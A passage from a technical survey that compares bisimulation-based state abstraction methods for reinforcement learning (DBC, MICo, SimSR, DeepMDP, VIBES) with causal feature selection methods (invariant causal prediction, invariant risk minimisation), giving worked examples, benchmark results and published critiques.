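The metric assigns distance zero to two observations that share the task state s and differ only in exogenous noise ξ, such as the scene on the television. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, by Luo, Ni and colleagues, proves this by induction on the passes of the computation above. All distances start at zero. Suppose every pair with the same s is still at distance zero after some number of passes, and take one such pair.

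1. The two observations give the same reward for every action, because reward depends only on s and the action. The first term is zero.
2. The next task state s′ has the same probabilities in both cases, because the noise does not influence it. The transport plan can therefore match each possible next observation with one that has the same s′.
3. Every matched pair is at distance zero by assumption, so the transport costs nothing, and the second term is zero too.

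The pair therefore stays at distance zero on every later pass. The argument still holds when the noise has its own dynamics, so in theory the metric removes a playing video as completely as camera grain.

### The version that learners use

According to *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022), the computation needed to find this metric exactly grows, in the worst case, with the fifth power of the number of states, and the method does not apply directly to continuous states. The maximum over actions also makes the metric hard to compute when actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints.

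Practical methods therefore replace the maximum with an average over the actions of the current policy π:

d^π(x₁, x₂) = |R^π(x₁) − R^π(x₂)| + γ W(P^π(· | x₁), P^π(· | x₂)),

where the transport costs inside W are now d^π. This version ignores actions that the robot would never take. For a robot that always washes, the distance between the two dirty states falls from 0.20 to 0.022, which is exactly the difference in their values. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) proves that in general the distance is at least as large as the difference in value under π.

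But the guarantee about noise now depends on the policy. The proof still works if π ignores ξ, but otherwise two observations with the same task state can lead to different actions and so to different rewards. Luo and colleagues show that this can happen even with an optimal policy. Suppose a robot holding a clean plate can receive a reward of 0.9 now or 1 on the next step. With γ = 0.9 these are equally good, so a policy that takes the first during football and the second during the news is optimal. The immediate rewards differ by 0.9, so the two observations are at least 0.9 apart.

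If an agent's policy already depends on a spurious feature such as wallpaper colour, the distance under that policy can separate kitchens by their wallpaper. Training an encoder on that distance then favours keeping the colour.

### Matching the metric

An encoder φ is a neural network that turns an observation x into a short vector z = φ(x), called the latent state. Metric methods draw pairs of past steps from memory and train the encoder so that the distance between two latent states matches the behavioural distance between the observations. Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), from 2020, minimises

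J = ( ‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ W₂(P̂(· | z₁, a₁), P̂(· | z₂, a₂)) )²,

where ‖ · ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. P̂ is a learned model that predicts the next latent state as a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviations σ. For two such Gaussians, W₂, a variant of the Wasserstein distance, is simply √(‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖σ₁ − σ₂‖²), so there is no transport problem to solve.

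Three later methods change parts of this loss.

- MICo (2021) does without the model and uses the next observations stored in memory. Its loss is ( U(x₁, x₂) − |r₁ − r₂| − γ U(x₁′, x₂′) )², where U combines the lengths of the two latent vectors with the angle between them. Because the next observations are independent draws, a state can be at a positive distance from itself. If washing succeeds with probability 0.9 and the robot always washes, a dirty plate is 0.18 away from itself, since one copy may come clean while the other stays dirty.
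- SimSR (2022) also uses independent draws, but takes them from a learned model. It measures distance as 1 − cos(z₁, z₂), which is zero for identical vectors.
- RAP (2022) corrects the reward term. If the policy is random, two visits to the same state can earn different rewards, so |r₁ − r₂| overstates the difference between the average rewards. RAP takes the average of (r₁ − r₂)² and subtracts the estimated variance of each reward, which leaves the squared difference between the averages.

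All of these methods also depart from the theory because the metric is defined for the current policy, while the rewards in memory come from older ones.

### Predicting reward and the next latent state

DeepMDP skips distances and turns the two requirements of bisimulation into two prediction tasks:

J_reward = (R̂(z, a) − r)²

J_next = −log P̂(z̄′ | z, a).

The second loss is called self-prediction because the model predicts the encoder's own output for the next observation. The bar over z′ marks this output as a fixed target during training. The agent's usual reinforcement learning loss also trains the encoder.

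An encoder whose latent state contains everything needed for both predictions defines a bisimulation, but not necessarily the coarsest one. An encoder that keeps information about the television also defines a bisimulation if its latent state includes enough to predict the next television scene. In theory, metric matching has an advantage here, because the exact metric assigns distance zero to observations that differ only in the television scene.

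Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, found that DBC does not provide this advantage. They ran its published code in a two-dimensional maze whose observations included five extra noise variables. When the noise was independent from step to step, the latent state varied much less with the noise than with the agent's position. When the noise was correlated over time, it affected the latent state much more. They suggest that the transition model learns to predict the noise, so two observations that differ only in noise get different predicted futures and therefore different latent states. In support of this, variation in the model's predictions closely tracked variation in the latent states. The exact metric would have removed both kinds of noise, so the failure comes from the approximation.

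### Seven methods on 370 configurations

Most earlier studies judged metric methods by their returns, while training the encoder with several losses at once. Luo and colleagues set out to measure the metric's own contribution. They compared five metric methods (DBC, MICo, SimSR, RAP and DBC-normed, a variant of DBC that caps the length of the latent vector) with two baselines that use no metric, DeepMDP and soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC is the standard algorithm on which they built all the other methods, and its encoder learns only from the reinforcement learning loss.

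The tasks come from the DeepMind Control suite, a set of simulated robots that balance, reach, walk and run. In 20 tasks the input is a list of physical quantities, and in 14 it is a camera image. The configurations break down as follows:

- 200 add independent Gaussian noise to the 20 state-based tasks, at ten settings.
- 84 give the 14 image tasks six backgrounds: the original one, still images in grey or colour, videos in grey or colour, and Gaussian noise.
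- 30 use a random matrix to mix noise into the state in six tasks, at five noise levels.
- 56 test the image tasks on backgrounds that were absent from training.

Each score is an average return between 0 and 1,000 after about two million steps, over 12 runs for state-based tasks and 5 for image tasks. The researchers simplified some methods to make the comparison fair, so the scores do not always reflect how the original systems perform. For example, they gave SimSR a single transition model instead of several.

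They also measured directly how well each encoder ignores noise. The denoising factor is

DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos).

Pos is the average latent distance between an observation and a copy with the same task state but fresh noise. Neg is the average latent distance between two observations drawn at random from the agent's experience. A score of 1 means the noise has no effect on the latent state, and 0 means changing the noise moves the latent state as far as switching to a random observation. A high score is only weak evidence that the encoder has kept the information the task requires. An encoder that recorded only the cart's position in CartPole would score 1, so the returns are still needed to judge the encoder.

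SimSR did best on most state-based tasks, in both return and denoising, and RAP did best on most image tasks. DBC, which other studies often use to represent metric methods, came last overall. The two baselines without a metric, DeepMDP and SAC, were competitive. With grey video backgrounds, average returns across the 14 image tasks were 726 for RAP, 661 for DeepMDP, 654 for SAC and 288 for DBC. RAP's lead is weak evidence for metric learning because its published settings include a coefficient of 10⁻⁶ in the latent distance. Luo and colleagues say this almost disables the metric part.

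Grey video, the usual test in this literature, was also a mild one. SAC averaged 675 on the original backgrounds and 654 with grey video, even though the background fills more than 92% of the pixels in every task. With Gaussian noise in the background, its average fell to 497. Doing well with grey video is therefore only weak evidence for a method, since an ordinary learner does well too.

New backgrounds at test time were harder. All seven methods struggled after training with a single still image as the background, which never changed during training. Colour video reduced performance more than grey video did.

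### Normalisation and the separate effect of the metric

SimSR rescales every latent vector to length one, but the other methods had no comparable step in most of the state-based tests. Luo and colleagues therefore added layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the coordinates of each latent vector to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned adjustment. The table gives returns at the strongest noise level, first without layer normalisation and then with it. In "walker" the agent has to run, and in "finger", which uses the hard version of the task, it has to turn an object to a target angle. The last column averages all six tasks.

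| Method | Walker, run | Finger, turn (hard) | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 635 → 535 | 178 → 496 | 435 → 546 |
| DeepMDP | 348 → 776 | 168 → 926 | 364 → 790 |
| DBC | 24 → 343 | 98 → 96 | 226 → 312 |
| DBC-normed | 629 → 760 | 415 → 473 | 520 → 570 |
| MICo | 456 → 611 | 207 → 335 | 411 → 516 |
| RAP | 649 → 662 | 111 → 201 | 399 → 491 |
| SimSR | 761 → 762 | 885 → 917 | 776 → 772 |

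Layer normalisation more than doubled DeepMDP's average and brought it level with SimSR. SimSR did not improve, presumably because it already normalised its vectors. Removing the self-prediction loss from a basic version of SimSR considerably reduced its performance. Normalisation and self-prediction therefore explain much of the success that had seemed to come from the metric.

SimSR's latent distance ranges from 0 to 2, so it cannot faithfully match the behavioural distance, whose upper limit in these tasks is between 100 and 400.

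In the most direct test, Luo and colleagues let a SAC agent with its own encoder collect the data, and trained a second encoder on the same data using only the metric loss. The agent never used the second encoder, so the metric could not affect which situations the agent encountered. In six state-based tasks, the metric loss alone removed some of the noise, but self-prediction alone removed more. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction helped only a little, and adding a metric loss generally did not help. On image tasks, the metric methods also took 1.5 to 2.2 times as long as SAC per training update, compared with 1.4 times for DeepMDP.

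When a random matrix mixed the noise into the inputs, returns dropped significantly for all seven methods as the noise grew, even with layer normalisation. The observation is x = A(s, ξ), where s is the state, ξ is the noise, and A is a square matrix of random numbers that stays the same throughout a run. Multiplying by the inverse of A recovers the state exactly, so no information is lost. DeepMDP and SimSR, the two methods that had relied most on self-prediction, performed best.

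### What newer methods add

Part of the metric's poor showing may be due to how these methods measure distance between latent states. Roh, Bae and Choi (2026), in *PAMD*, argue that a fixed formula can be too rigid to fit the behavioural distance. A freely learned one has the opposite problem, because it can fit the target by itself and leave the encoder almost untrained. Their compromise is

D(z₁, z₂) = √( (z₁ − z₂)ᵀ G(z₁, z₂) (z₁ − z₂) ),

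where a small network chooses the matrix G for each pair. G can stretch some directions and shrink others, but the distance still depends on the difference between the two vectors. They report substantially better final performance for several recent metric methods on image-based control. This leaves room for the metric to be useful, though higher returns do not show whether it adds anything to self-prediction.

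Bisimulation is also used in planning. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) trains a bisimulation encoder together with a model that predicts future latent states, without predicting reward. Its plans for navigation and manipulation still worked despite changed backgrounds and moving distractors. Its latent vectors were a tenth the size of those in DINO-WM, an earlier system.

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) returns to prediction and addresses its main theoretical gap, which is that the two losses don't force the encoder to leave out the television. Its method, VIBES, limits how much the latent state can hold by scaling the vector to a fixed length and then adding a little random noise. Like DeepMDP, it predicts the reward and the next latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state from the full history of observations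 and actions. If the second network does better, the current latent state lacks something useful, and training pushes the encoder to include it.

Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, which combines video backgrounds with changing robot colours and a moving camera. After 500,000 steps, its average return was 701 on videos not used in training. Removing the second network, leaving only the limited latent state and the two predictions, lowered the average to 606. HRSSM, an earlier bisimulation-based method, reached 599, a version of VIBES that reconstructed the image reached 417, and DBC reached 68. Removing the second network had a larger effect in one robot-arm task, turning a tap, where two of six runs failed to learn and the average return fell from 757 to 365.

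The robot-arm tests also show that an agent can do well without discarding the background. The robot worked in front of 88 indoor scenes, and Freed and colleagues counted how many of each latent state's nearest neighbours came from the same scene. In a cube-lifting task, the share was 8% for VIBES and 41% for DreamerV3, a leading method that learns by reconstructing images. Chance would give about 1%. Yet the two methods' returns did not differ significantly. DreamerV3 used about three times as many parameters, so a large enough network may have room for both the background and the task.

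The experiments thus give more support for training an encoder to meet bisimulation's two requirements than for using the metric built from them. An encoder trained to predict reward and its own next output usually learns to ignore much of the noise, as long as something constrains its latent vectors. The theory does not explain why this works so well, because an encoder that keeps all the information in its input also meets both requirements. Freed and colleagues attribute the removal of distractors in VIBES to the limited latent state, and they acknowledge that their theory does not cover this effect.

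## Causal feature selection: keeping what predicts the same way everywhere

Training an encoder to predict reward does not penalize it for keeping a spurious feature that predicts reward well throughout the training data. Causal feature selection tries to identify such features by comparing environments. If yellow wallpaper goes with dirty plates in one group of kitchens and with clean plates in another, its relation to the target changes, while the relation between the target and its causes stays the same.

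Statisticians developed the method for ordinary prediction, with no actions or time steps. The data are measurements of a target Y and candidate predictors X₁, …, Xₚ from two or more environments, and each measurement is labeled with its environment.

### The invariance principle

Since an intervention on one variable leaves the functions for all the others alone, as long as nobody intervenes on Y itself, the same function produces Y from its parents in every environment e:

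Yᵉ = g(Xᵉ_S\*, εᵉ).

Here S\* is the set of Y's parents, and the noise ε is independent of them and has the same distribution in every environment. The distribution of Y given its parents is therefore the same in every environment, however much the parents vary. This is the invariance principle, which the economist Trygve Haavelmo wrote about in 1944 under the name "autonomy". In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) use it to find the parents by searching for sets of predictors whose relation to Y does not change.

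Other sets of predictors can fail the test. If a set leaves out a parent, changes in that parent can look like changes in how Y behaves. A more distant ancestor predicts Y only through the variables in between, so it can stop predicting Y after an intervention on one of them. An effect of Y stops predicting Y reliably when something else disturbs that effect.

The principle also requires Y's noise to be independent of Y's parents, which is usually false if a hidden variable affects both Y and one of those parents. For some models with such hidden variables, Peters and colleagues give a weaker test that keeps the statistical guarantee but is harder to compute.

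### A worked example

Take one cause and one consequence of Y:

Y = X₁ + ε_Y

X₂ = Y + ε₂

Both noise terms have variance 1, and all averages are zero. The only difference between the environments is the variance of X₁, which is 1 in environment A and 4 in environment B. The variance of Y is therefore 2 in A and 5 in B, and the variance of X₂ is 3 in A and 6 in B. The best slope for predicting Y from X₂ alone is the variance of Y divided by the variance of X₂, or 2/3 in A and 5/6 in B. There are four subsets to check.

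| Predictors | Best prediction of Y in A | Best prediction of Y in B | Error variance in A | Error variance in B | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | no |
| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ | 1 | 1 | yes |
| X₂ | 2/3 X₂ | 5/6 X₂ | 2/3 | 5/6 | no |
| X₁ and X₂ | ½ X₁ + ½ X₂ | ½ X₁ + ½ X₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes |

The last row may be surprising, since X₂ does not cause Y. Someone who knows X₁ can use X₂ to estimate the noise in Y, because X₂ − X₁ equals ε_Y + ε₂. The two terms have equal variance, so the best estimate of ε_Y is half the difference. This calculation does not depend on how widely X₁ varies, so the pair passes.

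The pair also has half the error variance of X₁ alone, so a learner that only minimises training error will use both predictors. But if something disturbs X₂ and raises the variance of ε₂ from 1 to 9, the pair's error variance rises from 0.5 to 2.5, while that of X₁ alone stays at 1.

Invariance alone therefore does not identify the causes. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters and colleagues built on this principle, keeps only the variables that belong to every set that passes the invariance test. The sets {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} have only X₁ in common, so ICP returns {X₁}.

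### The procedure and its guarantee

With real data, ICP has to estimate these relations from samples:

1. For every subset S of the predictors, including the empty one, test the hypothesis that Y relates to the variables in S in the same way in every environment.
2. Return the variables that belong to every subset that the test did not reject.

For linear models, Peters and colleagues offer two tests. The faster one fits a single regression to the data from all environments and checks whether the residuals (actual minus predicted values) have the same mean and variance in each. The slower one leaves out each environment in turn, fits the regression to the others and checks its predictions on the one left out.

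If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability of at most α, the returned set Ŝ satisfies

P(Ŝ ⊆ S\*) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that everything ICP returns is a parent of Y. If the true set of parents passes its test, the intersection can't contain anything outside that set, and the true set fails with probability at most α. Mistakes about other subsets can't add a non-parent as long as the true set passes, so ICP needs no correction for the number of subsets, even if it runs thousands of tests.

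ICP can miss some or all of the parents without violating its guarantee. In the worked example, the set that is hard to reject is {X₂}. A regression on X₂ alone, fitted to equal amounts of data from A and B, has a slope of 7/9 and leaves residual variances of 0.70 in A and 0.85 in B. The faster test needs several hundred measurements from each environment to have an even chance of detecting that difference. With fewer, {X₂} will usually pass, and ICP will then return the empty set because {X₁} and {X₂} have no variables in common.

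The same thing happens when two predictors carry the same information. If a second instrument also recorded X₁ perfectly, each recording would pass the invariance test without the other, so ICP would return neither. An empty answer is harmless to a scientist who wants to avoid false claims about causes, but it is a serious fault in a feature filter because it discards information the task needs.

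ICP needs to know which environment each measurement belongs to, but not which variables the interventions affected. The grouping into environments must not depend on Y or its consequences. Sorting the measurements into high and low values of X₂ would break the guarantee, because a high X₂ is more common when ε_Y is high. Splitting the data by something that happened before Y is allowed. With only one environment, the empty set passes, so ICP returns nothing. Adding environments never reduces the number of parents that are identifiable in principle and may increase it, but if the total amount of data is fixed, each environment has less.

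In a gene-knockout dataset, the activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more when experimenters had disabled other genes than when they had not, so the empty set of predictors failed the test. The difference was no longer significant once Peters and colleagues accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W. That made YPL273W a plausible cause, but ICP would return it only if every other set that passed also contained it.

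### The number of subsets

A set of p predictors has 2ᵖ subsets, which is 1,024 for 10 predictors and more than a billion for 30. ICP has to test all of them unless the empty set passes or the sets accepted so far have no predictor in common. In either case the answer is certain to be empty, so ICP can stop early.

Peters and colleagues suggest two ways to shorten the search. One is to test only subsets of up to s variables if Y has at most s parents. The number of these subsets grows roughly as pˢ. The other is to reduce the list of candidates first with a standard method such as the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero. If this step keeps all the parents with probability at least 1 − α, the guarantee for the whole procedure weakens from 1 − α to 1 − 2α.

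### When ICP can find every parent

Peters and colleagues prove that the parents of Y are fully identifiable in linear models with Gaussian noise under any one of three conditions. All three conditions include one undisturbed environment and no interventions on Y.

- For each predictor, there is an environment in which a do-intervention fixes that predictor alone, at a value other than its usual average.
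- For each predictor, there is an environment that changes the noise of that predictor alone, by rescaling it so that its variance changes or by adding a shift.
- There is a single second environment that rescales or shifts the noise of all the predictors at once, by independent random amounts.

The condition "other than its usual average" matters because ICP can miss every parent when predictors are fixed at their averages. For example, let Y = X₂ + X₃ + ε_Y, where both predictors are parents of Y, X₂ = ε₂ and X₃ = −X₂ + ε₃, and let ε₂ and ε₃ have the same zero-mean distribution. In the undisturbed environment, X₂ cancels out and Y equals ε₃ + ε_Y. Fixing X₂ at its average of 0 leaves Y unchanged. Fixing X₃ at its average of 0 makes Y equal to ε₂ + ε_Y, which has the same distribution. The empty set therefore passes in all three environments, and ICP finds neither parent.

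These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The worked example meets none of them, because nothing disturbs X₂, yet ICP finds the right answer. A further theorem covers this case by showing that an intervention on a single parent is enough if that parent is not an ancestor of any other parent, every other parent has an arrow to it, and the coefficients do not cancel. Which variable changes matters more than how many do. If only the noise in X₂ had varied, the empty set would have passed and ICP would have returned nothing.

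### Invariant risk minimisation

ICP selects from a list of measured variables, so the causes have to be on the list. In a camera image, no single pixel is the state of the plate. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, introduced for such inputs, learns a representation instead of choosing a subset. A function Φ turns the raw input into features, and a second function w turns the features into a prediction. With Rᵉ for the average error in environment e, also called the risk, the objective is

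minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other w̄ gives a lower Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ).

The constraint means that a learner given only the features would choose the same w in every environment. For squared error, this is equivalent to requiring that the average of Y for any given feature values be the same in every environment where those values occur.

ICP requires the whole distribution to match across environments, including the noise. Arjovsky and colleagues show how this differs from IRM with a variant of the worked example in which the variance of the noise in Y equals the variance of X₁, at 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. ICP rejects even {X₁}, because the residual variance changes. IRM accepts it, because the slope is 1 in both environments. The pair {X₁, X₂} now fails, because the best weights on X₁ and X₂ change from 1/11 and 10/11 to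 1/21 and 20/21.

IRM picks the predictor with the lowest error among those that satisfy its constraint, with no counterpart to ICP's intersection step. In the original example, where only X₁ varies, that predictor is the average of X₁ and X₂, so even exact IRM with unlimited data would keep X₂, the consequence that ICP discards. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee that avoids this case by requiring more diverse environments.

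### The practical penalty

The exact objective is hard to solve because its constraint contains another optimisation problem. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ ( Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ), with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Φ now produces the prediction itself, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The gradient measures whether the error in environment e would fall if all the predictions were scaled slightly up or down. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training on the combined data, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

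In the worked example, the regression on X₂ alone had a slope of 7/9. If R is half the squared error, its gradient is 0.26 in environment A and −0.26 in environment B, so smaller predictions would reduce the error in A and larger ones would reduce it in B. The two gradients cancel when ordinary training adds them, but the penalty adds their squares, so it stays positive. For X₁ with a slope of 1, both gradients are zero.

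Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, in a linear setting, invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the training environments are numerous and diverse enough. For d inputs and a representation of rank r (roughly, one that keeps r independent features), the theorem requires about d − r + d/r environments, or 12 for 20 inputs and a rank of 10. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that the theorem assumes both Φ and w are linear. In simulations with 20 inputs, half of them causes and half consequences, IRM used only three environments and recovered the causal weights more accurately than ERM or ICP in all eight set-ups. ICP selected inputs conservatively and rejected most of the true causes.

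The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for digits 0–4 and 1 for digits 5–9, but a random quarter of the labels are flipped, so a classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Each image is also red or green. The colour doesn't match the label in 10% of images in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training but 17.1% in the test, because it relied mainly on colour. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A network given only grey images reached 73.0% in the test, so IRM had removed most of the effect of colour, even though colour was never identified as the spurious feature during training.

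### Too few environments, or a new one too far away

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse a model in which some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere and d_e other features relate to it differently in each environment. They assume unlimited data, so there is no sampling error. They prove that if the input is a linear mixture of these features, the IRM solution uses only the invariant ones when there are more than d_e environments. With d_e or fewer, and average feature values that are linearly independent across environments, the solution uses some of the changeable features.

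Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can keep spurious features because several changeable features can add up to one that looks stable. Suppose that in one group of kitchens, the wallpaper reading is 3 units above average for dirty plates and the lighting reading is 1 unit above. In a second group, wallpaper is 1 unit above and lighting is 3. For clean plates, the readings are equally far below average, and the noise is the same throughout. Each reading relates to dirt differently in the two groups, but their sum is 4 units above average for dirty plates in both. IRM therefore uses the sum, which lowers the error. In a third group, where both readings are 2 units below average for dirty plates, the sum wrongly indicates that those plates are clean.

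A camera image can contain hundreds of changeable features, so a handful of kitchens is far too few to meet this condition. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that with too few environments, a predictor can satisfy the constraint, use only changeable features, and make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor.

For nonlinear representations, they construct a predictor that behaves like the ideal one near the training data and like ERM everywhere else. It differs from the ideal predictor on a fraction of the training data that shrinks exponentially as d_e grows, so its penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different environment, it matches ERM on almost every input, and if the correlations reverse there, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. This proves that the IRMv1 objective is not a reliable way to distinguish the two predictors, but not that training would produce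 the bad one.

### A penalty that accepts too much

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) object to the step from exact IRM to IRMv1. Their example reduces Colored MNIST to two bits. The label Y is −1 or +1. X₁ stands for the digit's shape and differs from Y 10% of the time in every environment. X₂ stands for colour and differs from Y 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

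Exact IRM ignores X₂ and predicts 0.8 or −0.8 according to X₁. The version with a single multiplier, which IRMv1 approaches as λ grows, predicts 0.96 when both bits are +1 and 0.29 when X₁ is +1 and X₂ is −1. This version depends on colour even more than ERM does. The table shows the average loss (half the squared error). Always predicting 0 gives a loss of 0.50.

| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
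|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a single multiplier | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

True invariance requires the average label to be the same in every environment for each value of the prediction. The single multiplier imposes only one equation per environment, so errors at different prediction values can cancel out. Adding more environments of the same kind does not help. Kamath and colleagues show that the method produces the same predictor no matter how many environments are added in which colour differs from the label less than 28% of the time.

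The failure was milder in real networks. On Colored MNIST images with these error rates, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM in the test environment rather than worse. With the original rates, it clearly beat ERM.

Exact IRM can also choose badly when more than one predictor is invariant, because the invariance constraint doesn't determine which one to use. In another example from the same paper, two predictors satisfy the constraint in every possible environment. One always has a loss of 0.47, while the other's loss varies around that figure. If the second has a lower loss in the training environments, IRM chooses it, even though its worst-case loss is higher. The gap in this example is at most 0.03.

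Finite samples cause a separate problem, because estimated relations never match exactly across environments. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the single-multiplier version had found the right predictor and changed the error rates by at most 0.005. The method then learned to predict 0 every time. A moderate λ can avoid this, but they knew of no principled way to choose one.

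### Results on realistic images

The choice of λ matters a great deal in practice. Kamath and colleagues note that the original Colored MNIST experiment chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, which would not be available in real use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 networks to compare nine training methods on seven image datasets under three rules for choosing the settings. Each dataset has several environments, and each score is the average accuracy when each environment in turn is held out for testing. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

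| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Each training environment in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

IRM had a large advantage on Colored MNIST only when its settings were chosen using the test environment. Under each of the three rules for choosing settings, no method beat ERM's average over the seven datasets by more than one percentage point.

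The seven-dataset average is weaker evidence against IRM than it looks. IRM was designed for correlations that change, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environments differ in the kind of image, such as photographs and cartoons, and probably not in how an image relates to its label. The Colored MNIST columns are stronger evidence against it, because they show IRM losing its advantage on the problem its inventors built to demonstrate it.

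Part of ERM's strength came from augmenting the data with random cropping, colour changes and conversion to grey on all but the MNIST datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features, since a network learns to ignore whatever the augmentation varies. Augmentation can work with a single environment, but someone has to know in advance which features are safe to vary.

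### Replies to the critics

Most replies accept the objections and change the method. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey, describe several of them.

- Ahuja and colleagues found that classification needs stronger assumptions than regression, including overlap between the inputs seen in different environments. They added a limit on how much information the representation can carry, which solves some of the problems.
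- Risk extrapolation (REx), by Krueger and colleagues, aims for good performance on the worst of a range of mixtures that extends beyond the training environments. Under certain assumptions, it provably recovers the causal relation.
- Invariant-feature subspace recovery, by Wang and colleagues, looks directly for the space that the invariant features span. One version needs one more environment than there are dimensions of spurious features, in line with the threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found. Another also uses variances and covariances, and needs only a fixed number of environments however many spurious dimensions there are.

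The last result shows that the threshold limits IRM's objective, and that a method that makes stronger assumptions about the data can get below it.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) replaces IRM's condition with a related one, called MRI, and reports test losses on two versions of Colored MNIST, where guessing 50–50 gives a loss of 0.69. On the first version, ERM scored 0.73 and an ideal reference model scored 0.24. IRMv1 scored 0.69 or 0.47 depending on the optimisation procedure, and the MRI method scored 0.40 or 0.29. On the second version, the MRI method's best loss was 0.64, only slightly better than IRMv1's 0.69. Some of IRMv1's poor performance is therefore due to how it is optimised, but even with the better procedure its loss was higher than the MRI method's.

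Researchers were still extending IRM in 2025, when *Unsupervised Representation Learning* applied it to learning without labels. The counterexamples to IRM and IRMv1 are mathematical, so they still apply in 2026. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark scores, however, come from ResNet-50, an image network, so they are weak evidence about how IRM and ERM would compare on the much larger networks of 2026.

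## Which problems each approach suits

State abstraction and causal selection can both remove irrelevant features, such as wallpaper, from a robot's input. Zhang and colleagues, who combined the approaches, still write that the two apply to "drastically different types of problems". They say little about the differences, except that causal methods need extra assumptions to work in reinforcement learning. The table compares the standard version of each approach.

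| | State abstraction (bisimulation) | Causal selection (ICP) |
|---|---|---|
| What it removes | Distinctions between states | Whole variables |
| What it preserves | Rewards and transitions between groups, and so the best return | The relation between a target and its direct causes |
| Data | One MDP, either known or well explored | The same variables measured in two or more labelled environments |
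| Promise | No loss of return in that MDP | With probability at least 1 − α, it returns only parents of the target, and the target's relation to its full set of parents holds across the family |
| Answer that is always safe | Keep every state separate | Return no variables |

As the last row implies, a valid bisimulation can include irrelevant features, but it always includes everything the robot needs in that MDP, whereas a valid ICP result can omit almost all of it.

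Reinforcement learning also has an advantage in its data, which show the order of events. In Lyle's example, a predictor trained on snapshots learns only that rain and open umbrellas go together, while an agent that observes events over time learns that the rain comes first. This order settles the direction of many causal links, but not all.

State abstraction and causal methods address different problems but can give the same answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the observation is a list of variables, and the environments differ only in variables that never influence reward, then keeping all the causal ancestors of reward gives a bisimulation in every environment. Their phrase therefore describes the approaches' data and guarantees better than it describes their results. However, this bisimulation may not be the coarsest one, and some features cause one or both approaches to fail.

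### A feature that never changes in training

If every training kitchen has blue wallpaper, grouping states by the plate alone is a bisimulation in each kitchen, and so is grouping them by both plate and wallpaper. No check on the training data can rule out the second grouping, which Zhang and colleagues use as the counterexample in their Proposition 1.

The coin toss in Lyle's version is like a wall panel in a new kitchen that turns blue or yellow at random on every step. In training, scrubbing took "dirty, blue" to "clean, blue" with probability 0.9. In the new kitchen the probability is 0.45, because half of the clean plates now appear beside a yellow wall. Grouping states by plate and wall color is still a bisimulation within the new kitchen, since the chances of reaching each group depend only on the plate. But it fails Lyle's stronger condition for families of environments, which requires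 two states in the same group to have the same chances of reaching each group even if they come from different environments. Grouping by the plate alone meets this condition.

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) drops the wallpaper here because the wallpaper is constant, and a constant adds nothing to a regression that already has an intercept. If a set of variables that includes the wallpaper passes the invariance test, the same set without it also passes. ICP returns the intersection of the passing sets, so its output never includes the wallpaper.

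This advantage is smaller than it seems, because ICP would drop the water supply as well as the wallpaper if the taps had worked in every training kitchen. A robot that ignored the water supply would keep scrubbing under a dry tap. If a feature never varies in the training data, the data can't show whether it matters, so someone has to decide from knowledge of kitchens or vary the feature on purpose.

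### Two sensors that always agree

Suppose the robot's camera and the dirt sensor under the plate always agree during training. A policy that reads either one earns 0.89 from a dirty plate, and grouping states by either one produces the same groups, so state abstraction can't show which is spurious. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) returns neither, as it does whenever one predictor duplicates another.

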